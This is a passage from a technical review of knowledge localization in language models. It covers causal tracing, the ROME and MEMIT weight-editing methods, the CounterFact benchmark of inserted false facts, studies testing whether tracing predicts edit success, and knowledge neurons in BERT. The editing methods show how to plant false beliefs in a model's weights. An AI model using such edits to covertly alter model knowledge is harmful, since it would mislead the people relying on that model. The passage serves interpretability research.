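Some individual facts did not fit the pattern. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the important token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame". In another case, the model's answer that a musician played the piano seemed to depend mainly on the word "performing" in the prompt. The last two look more like good guesses than stored facts about a person. Meng and colleagues chose their 1,000 prompts because the model answered them correctly, which would not exclude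 lucky guesses.

From these traces they proposed that each middle MLP layer takes in a vector for the subject and outputs properties the model has memorized about it. The outputs add up, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. This proposal locates facts about subjects only as a class, in the middle MLP layers, each of which has millions of weights. It leaves open whether individual facts are separate from each other there.

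### Noise, windows and the choice of measure

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much causal tracing results depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Instead of adding noise, researchers can replace the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. The corrupted run then uses an ordinary prompt with its own answer, "Rome". (Agarwal's experiment with France and Japan used swaps of this kind.) Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of such prompts and restored five MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL. They saw a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but with swaps the peak was "not salient at all". Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps.

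Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise creates vectors unlike any that occurred in training, so that later parts of the network stop working normally. Their evidence comes from another task, completing "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads in GPT-2 small find the right name and copy it. On clean prompts, they give "Mary" 58% of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads worked as usual and attended to "John" instead. When they added noise to that token, the heads divided their attention almost evenly, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other.

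Meng and colleagues had tried other kinds of noise, including noise matched to the statistics of real input vectors, and the pattern remained. But matched noise still doesn't turn one name into another. Zhang and Nanda don't go as far as calling the results with noise illusory, and for addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swaps gave the sharper peak. The two kinds of corruption also remove different information. After a swap from the Eiffel Tower to the Colosseum, the prompt is still about a famous landmark in a European capital. Noise can remove that information too, so part of the peak with noise may come from restoring what kind of thing the subject is, rather than the particular fact.

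Zhang and Nanda also compared restoring several MLP layers together with restoring the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. With windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect peaked at 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. The peak for single layers was fairly weak. The joint effect may be larger because a restored window stops corrupted information from entering between its layers, or because the layers do something together that none of them does alone. In either case, the effect comes from the whole window and can't be assigned to the layer at its centre. If recall does need many of the ten layers, then the best-known evidence for localized facts is also evidence that each fact is spread over several layers.

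Even the importance of the last subject token depends partly on the measure. Zhang and Nanda compared probability with logit difference (the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and a wrong one). For each measure, they added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio, by probability | Ratio, by logit difference |
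|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise as the corruption and logit difference as the metric, the middle of the name mattered more than its end. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens instead of adding noise, and using logit difference, where possible. They also recommend trying single layers before windows of several layers.

These criticisms weaken the claim of a sharp peak at one spot more than they weaken the broader claim that MLP layers add information about the subject at the subject's tokens. The freezing test and Geva and colleagues also support the broader claim.

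### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes a single matrix, the W_out of one MLP layer. It treats this matrix as a *linear associative memory*, an idea from the early 1970s. Geva and colleagues treat each neuron as having its own key, but in ROME the key k is the full list of the layer's neuron activations, and the value v is the vector that W_out produces from it. A fact therefore involves every neuron that is active for the subject, so even a successful edit would not localize the fact to a few neurons.

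One can build such a memory by making a matrix for each key-value pair and adding the matrices, as in the four-weight layer in the previous section. Kowshik and Feucht (2024) explain in *Factual Association* that retrieval is perfect if the keys are perpendicular and have length 1. A matrix can hold more keys than it has perpendicular directions, but then it returns values with some error.

Suppose W already stores many old pairs as accurately as it can. Put the old keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and the old values as the columns of V. The aim is a matrix W_new that sends a chosen key k exactly to a new value v and otherwise fits the old pairs as closely as possible. The derivation has four steps:

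1. W minimizes the squared error on the old pairs. Setting the derivative of that error to zero gives W C = V Kᵀ, where C = K Kᵀ.
2. W_new minimizes the same error under the extra condition W_new k = v. The standard method for such conditions, a Lagrange multiplier, adds one term with an unknown vector Λ: W_new C = V Kᵀ + Λ kᵀ.
3. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (W_new − W) C = Λ kᵀ, and therefore W_new = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ.
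4. Putting this into W_new k = v gives Λ = (v − W k) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀ k).

The edit adds a column vector multiplied by a row vector, which gives a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name. The numerator in step 4 is the difference between the value we want and the layer's current value. C records which directions the old keys use most, and its inverse reduces the edit's effect along those directions. Nobody has a list of a model's real keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 activation vectors collected by running the model on Wikipedia text.

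The key k is the average of the layer's activations at the subject's last token, taken over several short texts that end with the subject. The value v is an output vector that would make the model predict the new object, found by a search that leaves the weights fixed. The search also penalizes changes in how the model continues a phrase such as "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

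### A worked edit

A case with two dimensions shows what such an edit does to other facts. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and let C be the identity too. We want the key (1, 0) to produce (0, 1) instead of (1, 0). The required change is Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and multiplying it by the key gives the matrix to add:

| | W | Added matrix | W_new |
|---|---|---|---|
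| First row | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Second row | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

We can now compare the outputs for three keys:

| Key | Overlap with the edited key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit works and doesn't change the output for the perpendicular key. But the third key overlaps with the edited one by 0.6, so its output also shifts, unintentionally, by 0.6 times the change, or (−0.6, 0.6).

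As in the four-weight layer, a fact can share weights with other facts and still be separate from them if its key is perpendicular to theirs. But separability also becomes a matter of degree, because a fact whose key overlaps slightly with the other keys is only slightly entangled with those facts.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the general rule that the unwanted change equals the overlap times the intended change, with overlap measured after a correction for C. They then measured overlaps between keys in six families of models, including GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama 3, and found some in every layer of every model they examined, so none of those layers allows perfectly clean edits. Most overlaps were close to zero, though a few were much larger, and the keys were closer to perpendicular in larger models. One edit may therefore do little harm while many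 together do a lot. Hu and colleagues report that dozens or hundreds of successive edits can make a model unusable. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) also found that edits increasingly affected other facts in the model as the number of edits grew.

### What the edits changed

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model, such as that Gazi University has its headquarters in Glasgow (the true answer is Ankara). Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model assigns a higher probability to the false object than to the true one. The paraphrase score measures the same thing with reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score uses prompts about other subjects with the same true object, such as other organizations based in Ankara, and is the share for which the true object is still more probable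 than the false one.

| Model | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Fine-tuning, which continues training on the new statement, also inserted the false fact, but it made many answers about neighbouring subjects wrong. A method that edits individual "knowledge neurons" reached an efficacy of only 28.7% in GPT-2 XL. ROME's edits also showed up in free text. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote that the tower was across from St. Peter's Basilica. When Meng and colleagues changed attention weights in a later layer instead, the model completed the original prompt with "Rome" but, when asked what the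 tower was, still described it as a symbol of France. The MLP edit had evidently changed something that the model uses for many different prompts.

These results are impressive, but they cover only half of the separability test. The neighbourhood prompts concern *other* subjects, and CounterFact has no score for other facts about the *same* subject. Facts about the same subject are most at risk, because ROME computes its key from the subject alone. Merkel's mother tongue and the office she held would have nearly the same key, with an overlap close to 1. When an edit changes the first fact, only the search for v protects the second, and the penalty used in that search covers little more than what sort of thing the subject is. Edits sometimes changed even that. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used it for years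 "as a standard for Microsoft Office".

The edits also work in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle's location doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which requires a second edit. If the model stores these as two items, they don't correspond neatly to one belief that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

The same group soon extended the method to many facts at once in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), calling the new version MEMIT. MEMIT edits several chosen layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It first computes what the vector at the last subject token should be after the last of these layers. It then goes through the layers in order and changes each one's W_out so that every layer supplies a roughly equal share of the change needed to reach that vector.

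MEMIT inserted 10,000 CounterFact statements into GPT-J with an efficacy of 98.9% and a neighbourhood score of 73.7%. ROME, which must make its edits one at a time, got worse from about 32 edits onwards. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) notes that ROME also requires each new key to produce exactly its new value, while MEMIT finds the best overall fit, which lets it solve for a whole batch together. MEMIT spreads each inserted fact over six layers in GPT-J because its designers chose to do so, so the spread is not evidence about how training stored the original fact.

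### From a successful edit to a stored fact

Meng and colleagues connected the two lines of evidence by applying ROME at many layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalized best to new wordings around layer 18, roughly where tracing had found the largest MLP effects. They concluded that they understood "not only *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*". On this reading, tracing finds where a model stores a fact, and editing confirms the location. Such localized storage seemed to be the kind of hidden code that Ramsey and his coauthors had admitted they could not rule out.

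Meng's thesis, *Interpreting and Editing Memory in Large Transformer Language Models* (2024), still described recall as a "sparse, localizable computation" in MLP weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) introduces ROME as a method that first identifies the responsible parameters by causal tracing. In practice, people often skip that step. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, used ROME to edit moral judgements but took the default layer from a software package instead of tracing.

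The inference has two gaps. Tracing restores activations, so it shows at most where information about the subject is available during a run, not which weights store the fact. Editing was supposed to show which weights those are. That conclusion requires assuming that if changing certain weights changes the answer, those weights stored the old answer, and this is the assumption that most needs testing.

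ROME's formula gives a reason for doubt, because it doesn't require W to contain the old fact. Suppose W were all zeros and stored nothing. With C as the identity and a key of length 1, the formula would give W_new = v kᵀ, which sends k to v just as reliably. In a real model, most layers will have a distinctive activation pattern for "Space Needle", whether or not they store its location. That pattern can serve as a key, and the search for v can look for an output strong enough to outweigh what the other layers contribute.

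Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that something like this can happen in real models. An MLP layer's activations can differ between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum along a direction that has no influence on the output. Along a second direction, which could influence the output, the activations are normally the same for both. The direction halfway between these two both distinguishes the landmarks and can influence the output, so patching along it can switch the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. They also showed that such a patch has a roughly equivalent rank-one edit. An edit can therefore succeed by creating a new route to an answer, without changing the weights that stored the old one.

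The agreement between tracing and editing across layers doesn't settle the matter either, because Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. Middle layers could be the best place to edit any fact, regardless of where the model stores it. To find out, we have to check, for each fact, whether edits work better at the layers where tracing locates it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* did this and found almost no relation between tracing results and editing success.

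## Tests of whether causal tracing predicts where an edit will work

*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, by Hase, Bansal and colleagues, compares causal tracing with editing results separately for each fact. This avoids a problem with averages, which can match even when tracing picks the wrong layer for every fact. Suppose tracing puts one fact at layer 4 and another at layer 8, but the first is easiest to edit at layer 8 and the second at layer 4. The average is layer 6 for both tracing and editing, although tracing picks the wrong layer to edit for both facts.

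### One fact at a time in GPT-J

They used GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights in 28 layers, and about a tenth of CounterFact. To make sure that there was something to locate, they kept only facts that the model already knew, meaning that the right answer appeared in the first 36 tokens it generated. GPT-J passed on 32.6% of the prompts, which left 652 facts. Tracing placed many of these outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit in this model. (Hase and colleagues count layers from 1. These are the layers that MEMIT's designers number 3 to 8.)

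They then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. One prompt was "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and the edit was supposed to change the answer from "Spain" to "Sweden". They measured success by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability the edit achieved:

rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

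If the probability of "Sweden" went from 0.01 to 0.90, the rewrite score would be 0.89 / 0.99, or about 0.90. The tracing effect at a layer was the largest effect, at any token, of restoring the MLP outputs of the five consecutive layers centred on it.

If edits work best where a fact is stored, and tracing finds that place, then edits to a layer should work better on the facts that tracing locates there. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse on those facts. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

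Hase and colleagues also pooled the edits at all nine layers and tried to predict the rewrite score in three ways.

| Prediction based on | Question it answers | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Layer alone | How much depends on which layer was edited, whatever the fact? | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect alone | Do edits work better wherever the tracing effect is larger? | 1.6% |
| Both | Among edits at the same layer, does the tracing effect help to predict which work better? | 94.8% |

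The first prediction assigns every edit the average score for its layer. The third fits a separate line for each layer and improves on the first by 0.1 percentage points, which is what tracing adds when the layer is already known.

### Was there anything left to predict?

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. If nearly every edit succeeds, there are few failures to predict, so even a perfect localization method would look useless.

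The last layer accounts for most of the variation. The published prediction errors imply that the scores had a variance of about 0.101, and differences between layers made up 94.7% of it, or about 0.0955. If eight layers averaged about 0.98 and the ninth was lower by a gap g, the variance between layers would be

(1/9) × (8/9) × g²

This gives a gap of about 0.98, so edits at layer 28 must have scored close to zero. ROME is designed to change the MLP output at the subject's last token, and only attention can carry that change to the end of the prompt. Layer 28 is the last layer, so no attention follows its MLP. The 94.7% therefore mostly reflects one layer where ROME can't work, and gives little information about differences among the other eight.

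The layer left 5.3% of the variance unexplained, and tracing explained about a fiftieth of that. The ceiling limited how much tracing could add, but it doesn't explain why tracing captured so little of what remained. Still, predictions from the layer alone missed by only 2 points on average, and differences that small may be mostly noise, so the objection is a good one for the rewrite score alone.

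But the high scores also count against the argument that a successful edit confirms where a fact is stored. ROME rewrote the same facts almost perfectly at layers 1, 13 and 25, so success at any one of them can't show that the fact was stored there.

### Five editing problems

Hase and colleagues wondered whether inserting a false fact was the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing. Knowing where a fact is might be more useful for erasing it, for example. They tried four more editing problems, some closer to what tracing does. They tested each with ROME, MEMIT spread over five layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five, with a limit on how far the weights could move.

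| Problem | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit | Explained by layer alone | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | normal | raise "Sweden" | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | normal | raise the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | normal | lower "Spain" | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | normal | raise "Spain" further | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 points |
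| Fact Forcing | noisy | raise "Spain" | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 points |

Fact Forcing is the editing problem most similar to causal tracing, because both start from a noisy subject and try to restore the true answer. Tracing helped most here, adding 2.7 points for fine-tuning one layer and 3.2 points for fine-tuning five. The effect is statistically significant and in the expected direction. But nobody needs to make a model answer correctly about a subject hidden by noise. Even for this problem, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

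The variants partly answer the ceiling objection. Hase and colleagues report that the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average (the 20 values in their table average about 61%), which leaves much more variance for tracing to explain than the original 5.3%. For Tracing Reversal with fine-tuning at one layer, the layer explained only 6.7%, and tracing still added nothing. The tracing effect alone explained at most 10.4% of the variance for any combination of problem and method.

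These figures are shares of the variation in edit success, though, and don't show how large that variation was. If fine-tuning succeeded almost equally at every layer, the choice of layer would explain little, and there would again be nothing for causal tracing to predict.

The paraphrase scores are more convincing. For ordinary ROME edits, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in how well the new answer carried over to reworded prompts. Edits at layer 28 must fail on these prompts too, so for the layer to explain so little, scores must have varied a lot between facts edited at the same layer. Tracing could have explained much of that variation, but including it raised the variance explained by only 2.4 percentage points. When Hase and colleagues averaged the rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, the relation between tracing effects and the average was slightly negative at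 most layers. The ceiling therefore weakens the conclusion less than it weakens the best-known figures, 94.7% and 94.8%.

### Other checks

Hase and colleagues also got much the same result when they used windows of ten layers, when they measured effects only at the subject's last token, and when they used a different localization method that set MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. The result held for a second dataset, made of questions, and for GPT-2 XL, though in that model they tested only Error Injection and Fact Forcing.

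One possible explanation for the mismatch between tracing and editing is that facts are spread so widely that every layer stores a part of each. Any edit would then hit some of the fact, and tracing would have no single place to find. A test of this explanation used the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces, for which at most three layers besides the peak had even half the peak's effect. Tracing still added only 0.2 points to the prediction for these facts. So wide spreading, at least as tracing measures it, doesn't explain the mismatch.

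Another measure concerns an edit's effect on other facts about the same subject. Before each edit, GPT-J continued a phrase such as "Paris is a" five times. The measure is how much less probable those continuations became after the edit. By this measure, editing later layers was generally better, which is nearly the opposite of the result on the other scores. There may therefore be no single best place to edit, even on average, because the best layer depends on which side effects one wants to avoid.

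None of these checks accounts for unreliable tracing. A noisy measurement correlates weakly even with things it ought to predict. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced a few facts in GPT-2 XL using different wordings. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the peak was at layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in".

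The first and third of these prompts are identical up to the end of the subject. Because information only moves forward through the prompt, the clean vectors at "Eiffel Tower" must be identical too, yet the peak moved by four layers. Either the random noise moved it, or the peak depends on what the model does after the subject. These are single cases, which Benz and colleagues offer as illustrations. But if a fact's traced position changes with the wording, that position is a poor guide to which weights store the fact.

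### Why edits work at layers that tracing doesn't pick out

Hase and colleagues favour the simplest explanation, that tracing shows where activations carry a fact, which is a separate question from where best to edit. If so, different methods for finding important activations should agree with one another but still fail to predict the best layers for editing.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested this mainly on LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. They compared causal tracing with two other methods, a gradient-based estimate of each MLP output's importance and zeroing MLP outputs. They also measured how well edits worked at each position of a four-layer window. In Dream, both of the other methods ranked the layers almost exactly as tracing did, with a rank correlation of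 0.98, but tracing and editing correlated at only 0.33. Edits kept working well in later layers where the tracing effect had already faded. In LLaDA, however, tracing and editing also correlated at 0.98. These results are averages over facts, so they don't contradict the result for GPT-J, but they show that tracing can sometimes predict where edits will work.

That explanation doesn't account for how an edit can succeed at a layer that has nothing to do with the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that the edit overrides what other layers contribute, which ROME's formula allows. If so, the old fact should survive in the weights, and the new answer may emerge differently from the old one.

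Benz and colleagues saw something like this when they changed Elon Musk's birthplace in GPT-2 XL. Before the edit, "South" (for South Africa) became the model's top candidate at layer 42. After they used ROME at layer 17 to change the answer to Germany, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the stored birthplace, we would expect the new answer to emerge at about the same depth as the old one. Its earlier appearance is what we would expect from an override, though this is only one fact.

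Ramsey's separability test requires that a system be able to lose one fact as well as gain one. If an edit only overrides a fact, so that the model outputs "Germany" while its weights still store "South Africa", the model hasn't lost the original fact, and the edit can't show that the fact was separable.

Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This goes further than overriding, because it implies that the edited layer could have stored the fact in the ordinary way. If so, edited facts should behave like learned ones, and editing one well-chosen layer should work for nearly all facts, wherever training stored them. The Musk case doesn't fit the first prediction. Hase and colleagues also point out a difficulty for their hypothesis. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, because later layers depend on the right input from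 earlier ones, so it ought to matter where a fact enters the stream.

Another explanation, proposed by Hochman and colleagues, is that a model must process the subject in several steps before it can give the answer, and an edit works by changing any step the model can't skip, whether or not the fact is stored there. If so, edits should fail at layers the model doesn't need for that fact, and the best layer to edit should differ between facts that need different layers. They made no edits, so they haven't tested either prediction.

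Their idea has some indirect support. They found that, on average, the model needs no further processing of the subject after about layer 5 in Llama 3.1 8B and about layer 8 in Qwen3 8B. Park and Jo tested two closely related models and found that edits worked best at layers 1–4 in Llama-3-8B and layers 7–10 in Qwen2.5-7B. But ROME's success at layers 21 and 25 of GPT-J is hard to explain this way unless GPT-J keeps processing the subject until much later layers, and overriding explains it more easily.

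### Edits at randomly chosen places

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests whether a successful edit is evidence for a location. It studies truthfulness, a general tendency, in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true answers from false ones using each head's output, and had used the probes to pick 16 heads. Adding a fixed vector to the outputs of those heads made the model more truthful.

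Wang and Veitch first repeated this with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The selected heads did far better, and the random ones often had no noticeable effect. The gap seems to support locating truthfulness in the selected heads, but the method might simply find poor edits at other heads, because the fixed vector came from the same activations used to select the heads.

They therefore searched for the best edit at each set of heads, using a training objective that favours true answers over false ones. At the selected heads, the best edit worked about as well as training the attention output weights in every layer. At random heads, it often worked just as well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each as effective, though the probes had rated none of the five highly. The selected heads did slightly better only on multiple-choice questions.

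ROME's success at different layers is a flawed guide to where facts are stored, because ROME finds edits by one particular procedure, with settings that its designers tuned at particular layers. Its edits may generalize best around layer 18 of GPT-2 XL because the facts are there, or because the procedure happens to work well there. To tell these apart, one would have to compare the best possible edit at each layer. For truthfulness, that comparison removed nearly all of the difference. This result may not carry over to a single fact, such as that Merkel's mother tongue is German, since a general tendency may be much easier to shift from anywhere in a network than one answer about one person.

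### Editing the lookup stage

The evidence on the other side comes from a different kind of localization. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that causal tracing selects the wrong components because it considers only the model's final output. Many components affect the output by extracting an answer the model has already looked up. Editing these may hide the answer without changing its source. Guo and colleagues looked for the earlier stage, where MLP layers add facts to the subject's vector.

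They did this in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using a different method for each of two datasets. For 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football, they trained probes to predict each athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and selected the MLP layers over which accuracy rose fastest. For CounterFact, whose answers are too varied for such probes, they first found the components that affect the output directly, then the MLP layers that contribute most through those components.

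Next they fine-tuned only the selected components to replace some of the facts, for instance to give each of 16 or 64 athletes a wrong sport. They compared this with editing a similar number of weights chosen by causal tracing or at random, and with training the whole model. The differences were largest in three tests that went beyond the original prompt:

- In multiple-choice questions about the athletes, models edited at the lookup layers chose the new sport more often than models edited in any other way, by over 40 percentage points.
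- Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits chosen by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.
- Probes could still read the original sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy after edits chosen by causal tracing. After edits to the lookup layers, they found it much less often.

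The last two results are what the override explanation predicts for edits in the wrong place. They also show why the choice of test matters. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* mainly measured whether a model gives a new answer, which an edit almost anywhere can achieve. Location does seem to matter if the aim is to remove the old answer.

The advantage was less clear in some tests. When Guo and colleagues edited models to associate every athlete in one sport with golf instead, most ways of choosing which components to edit worked about equally well. On CounterFact, edits to the lookup layers did best on multiple-choice questions and paraphrases, but the relearning test didn't distinguish between the methods because none of the edited models relearned the facts.

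They also chose one set of layers for each collection of facts and model, so they did not test whether locating a *particular* fact helps to edit it, as the GPT-J experiments did. Their results support a lookup stage that many facts share. A model could have such a stage even if the facts within it were thoroughly mixed together, so the results are only weak evidence that facts are stored separately.

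### Best layers in newer models

If different facts were in different layers, choosing the layer separately for each fact should make edits more accurate. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) measured the possible gain in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*. They edited every fact at every layer of three models with an improved version of ROME, then compared each fact's best layer with the single layer that did best overall. The table gives the accuracy of the edits on CounterFact and on WikiBio, which has longer queries.

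| Model | CounterFact, best layer for each fact | CounterFact, one fixed layer | WikiBio, best layer for each fact | WikiBio, one fixed layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 98.7% | 89.0% | 82.6% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 100% | 99.95% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Gemma3-12B | 100% | 100% | 93.0% | 85.4% |

On CounterFact, editing the same layer for every fact leaves almost no room for improvement. This ceiling was evidently not unique to GPT-J, and no method of locating individual facts could improve edits like these much. WikiBio leaves more room, but the gap there overstates the benefit of choosing a layer for each fact, because the best of dozens of attempts will score higher than one fixed layer even if the differences between layers are due to chance.

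The best fixed layers were largely the same across datasets but differed from model to model. This fits the idea that a good layer for editing depends mainly on the model and editing method and only a little on the fact. It is evidence against a strong version of the "necessary step" explanation, in which facts that depend on different layers would have to be edited at different layers.

Tracing does help somewhat in choosing that one layer. Datta and colleagues found that it led to better edits than choosing a layer at random. Their own method calculates how small changes to a layer's weights would affect the old answer and the new one, and picks the layer where the two sets of effects are most closely aligned. In GPT-2 XL, it beat tracing on overall score in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and editing method in their main comparison, by about 2% on average. It measures the effect of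 changing weights directly, which is more relevant to editing than a map of activations.

Two studies of models that handle more than text also report some benefit from tracing. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), edits were better and more specific at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. Like Meng and colleagues' work on GPT-2 XL, this study compared a few settings and did not predict results for individual facts. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of choosing layers in Gemma3. Edits succeeded in 94.8% of cases in the last three layers, 95.2% in layers chosen by tracing and 96.0% in layers chosen separately for each input. But choosing layers for each input scored slightly lower on one of the two measures of generality, at 91.1% against 93.1% and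 93.3% for the other two methods. Differences this small give little reason to think that tracing or choosing layers for each input located the stored facts.

### What researchers have repeated since GPT-J

The tracing pattern itself has mostly replicated. Park and Jo found the usual peak in early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and a weaker one in LLaDA and Dream. The exception was a small model, DiffuGPT-m, where tracing peaked at the subject's *first* token. Edits to that model still worked best at the last token, succeeding in 91% of cases compared with 62% at the first, so using tracing to choose the token would have given the wrong one as well.

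*Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced causal tracing on Gemma-2-2B and chose layers 3 to 10 for its edits. *Moir* (2026) traced base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. In Qwen3, the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. It seems more likely that this training changed how the rest of the network uses stored facts than that it moved a large body of them up six layers.

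Some researchers still treat such peaks as storage sites. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules in GPT-J and found peaks at layers 2–4 for formulas and verbal descriptions, and at layers 13–15 for concrete instances. It describes these as storage patterns and uses them to decide where to edit each form of a rule. The peaks may well show that the model processes these forms differently, but the GPT-J results don't justify concluding that it stores them in different places.

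The finding that edits work across a wide range of layers has reappeared in newer models, including Dream. The mismatch between tracing and editing is less consistent across models, as the contrast between Dream and LLaDA shows. The central result, that tracing barely predicts where an *individual* fact is easiest to edit, rests on narrower evidence. Hase and colleagues established it in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, and Datta and colleagues report that Hase's 2024 doctoral thesis confirmed it in further models. None of the newer studies described here repeated the fact-by-fact regression. Repeating it with a measure of whether the old fact is really gone, such as the relearning test Guo and colleagues used, would avoid the ceiling and come much closer to testing where the fact was stored.

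## Neuron-level studies of fact lookup in MLP layers

The tracing and editing experiments mostly compared whole layers, so they leave open whether a fact depends on only a few neurons within them. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues claimed to have found such neurons in BERT, an older model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it.

### Knowledge neurons

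The study covered 27,738 facts, each in several wordings, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". To score a neuron, Dai and colleagues raised its activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps. At each step they measured how steeply the probability of the right answer rose with the activation.

score = a × average slope between 0 and a

Multiplying a slope by a distance gives a change, so the score is roughly how much the answer's probability would fall if someone set the neuron to zero.

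For each wording, they kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth as high as the top one. Of these, they kept only the neurons that recurred in more than 70% of the wordings, which should filter out neurons that respond to grammar or to particular words. They then adjusted the 70% threshold for each relation until the average fact had between two and five neurons. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864 in the model. But that average largely reflects how they adjusted the threshold, so it is weak evidence of how many neurons BERT uses for a fact.

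For comparison, they put the most *active* neurons through the same filter.

| | Neurons chosen by score | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability when set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the answer's probability when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

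If the probability of "Dublin" was 0.60, a drop of 29% would leave it at about 0.43. Some drop was almost certain, because the method selects neurons by nearly the same measure. The 71% of the probability that remained on average is more informative, because it means that most of the support for the answer came from elsewhere in the network.

A more independent test used sentences from the web that had played no part in selecting the neurons. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 for sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer (with the answer then blanked out), and 0.019 for sentences that mentioned only the subject. The neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland", but not to a sentence inviting tourists to enjoy Dublin. They evidently respond to the relation as well as the names.

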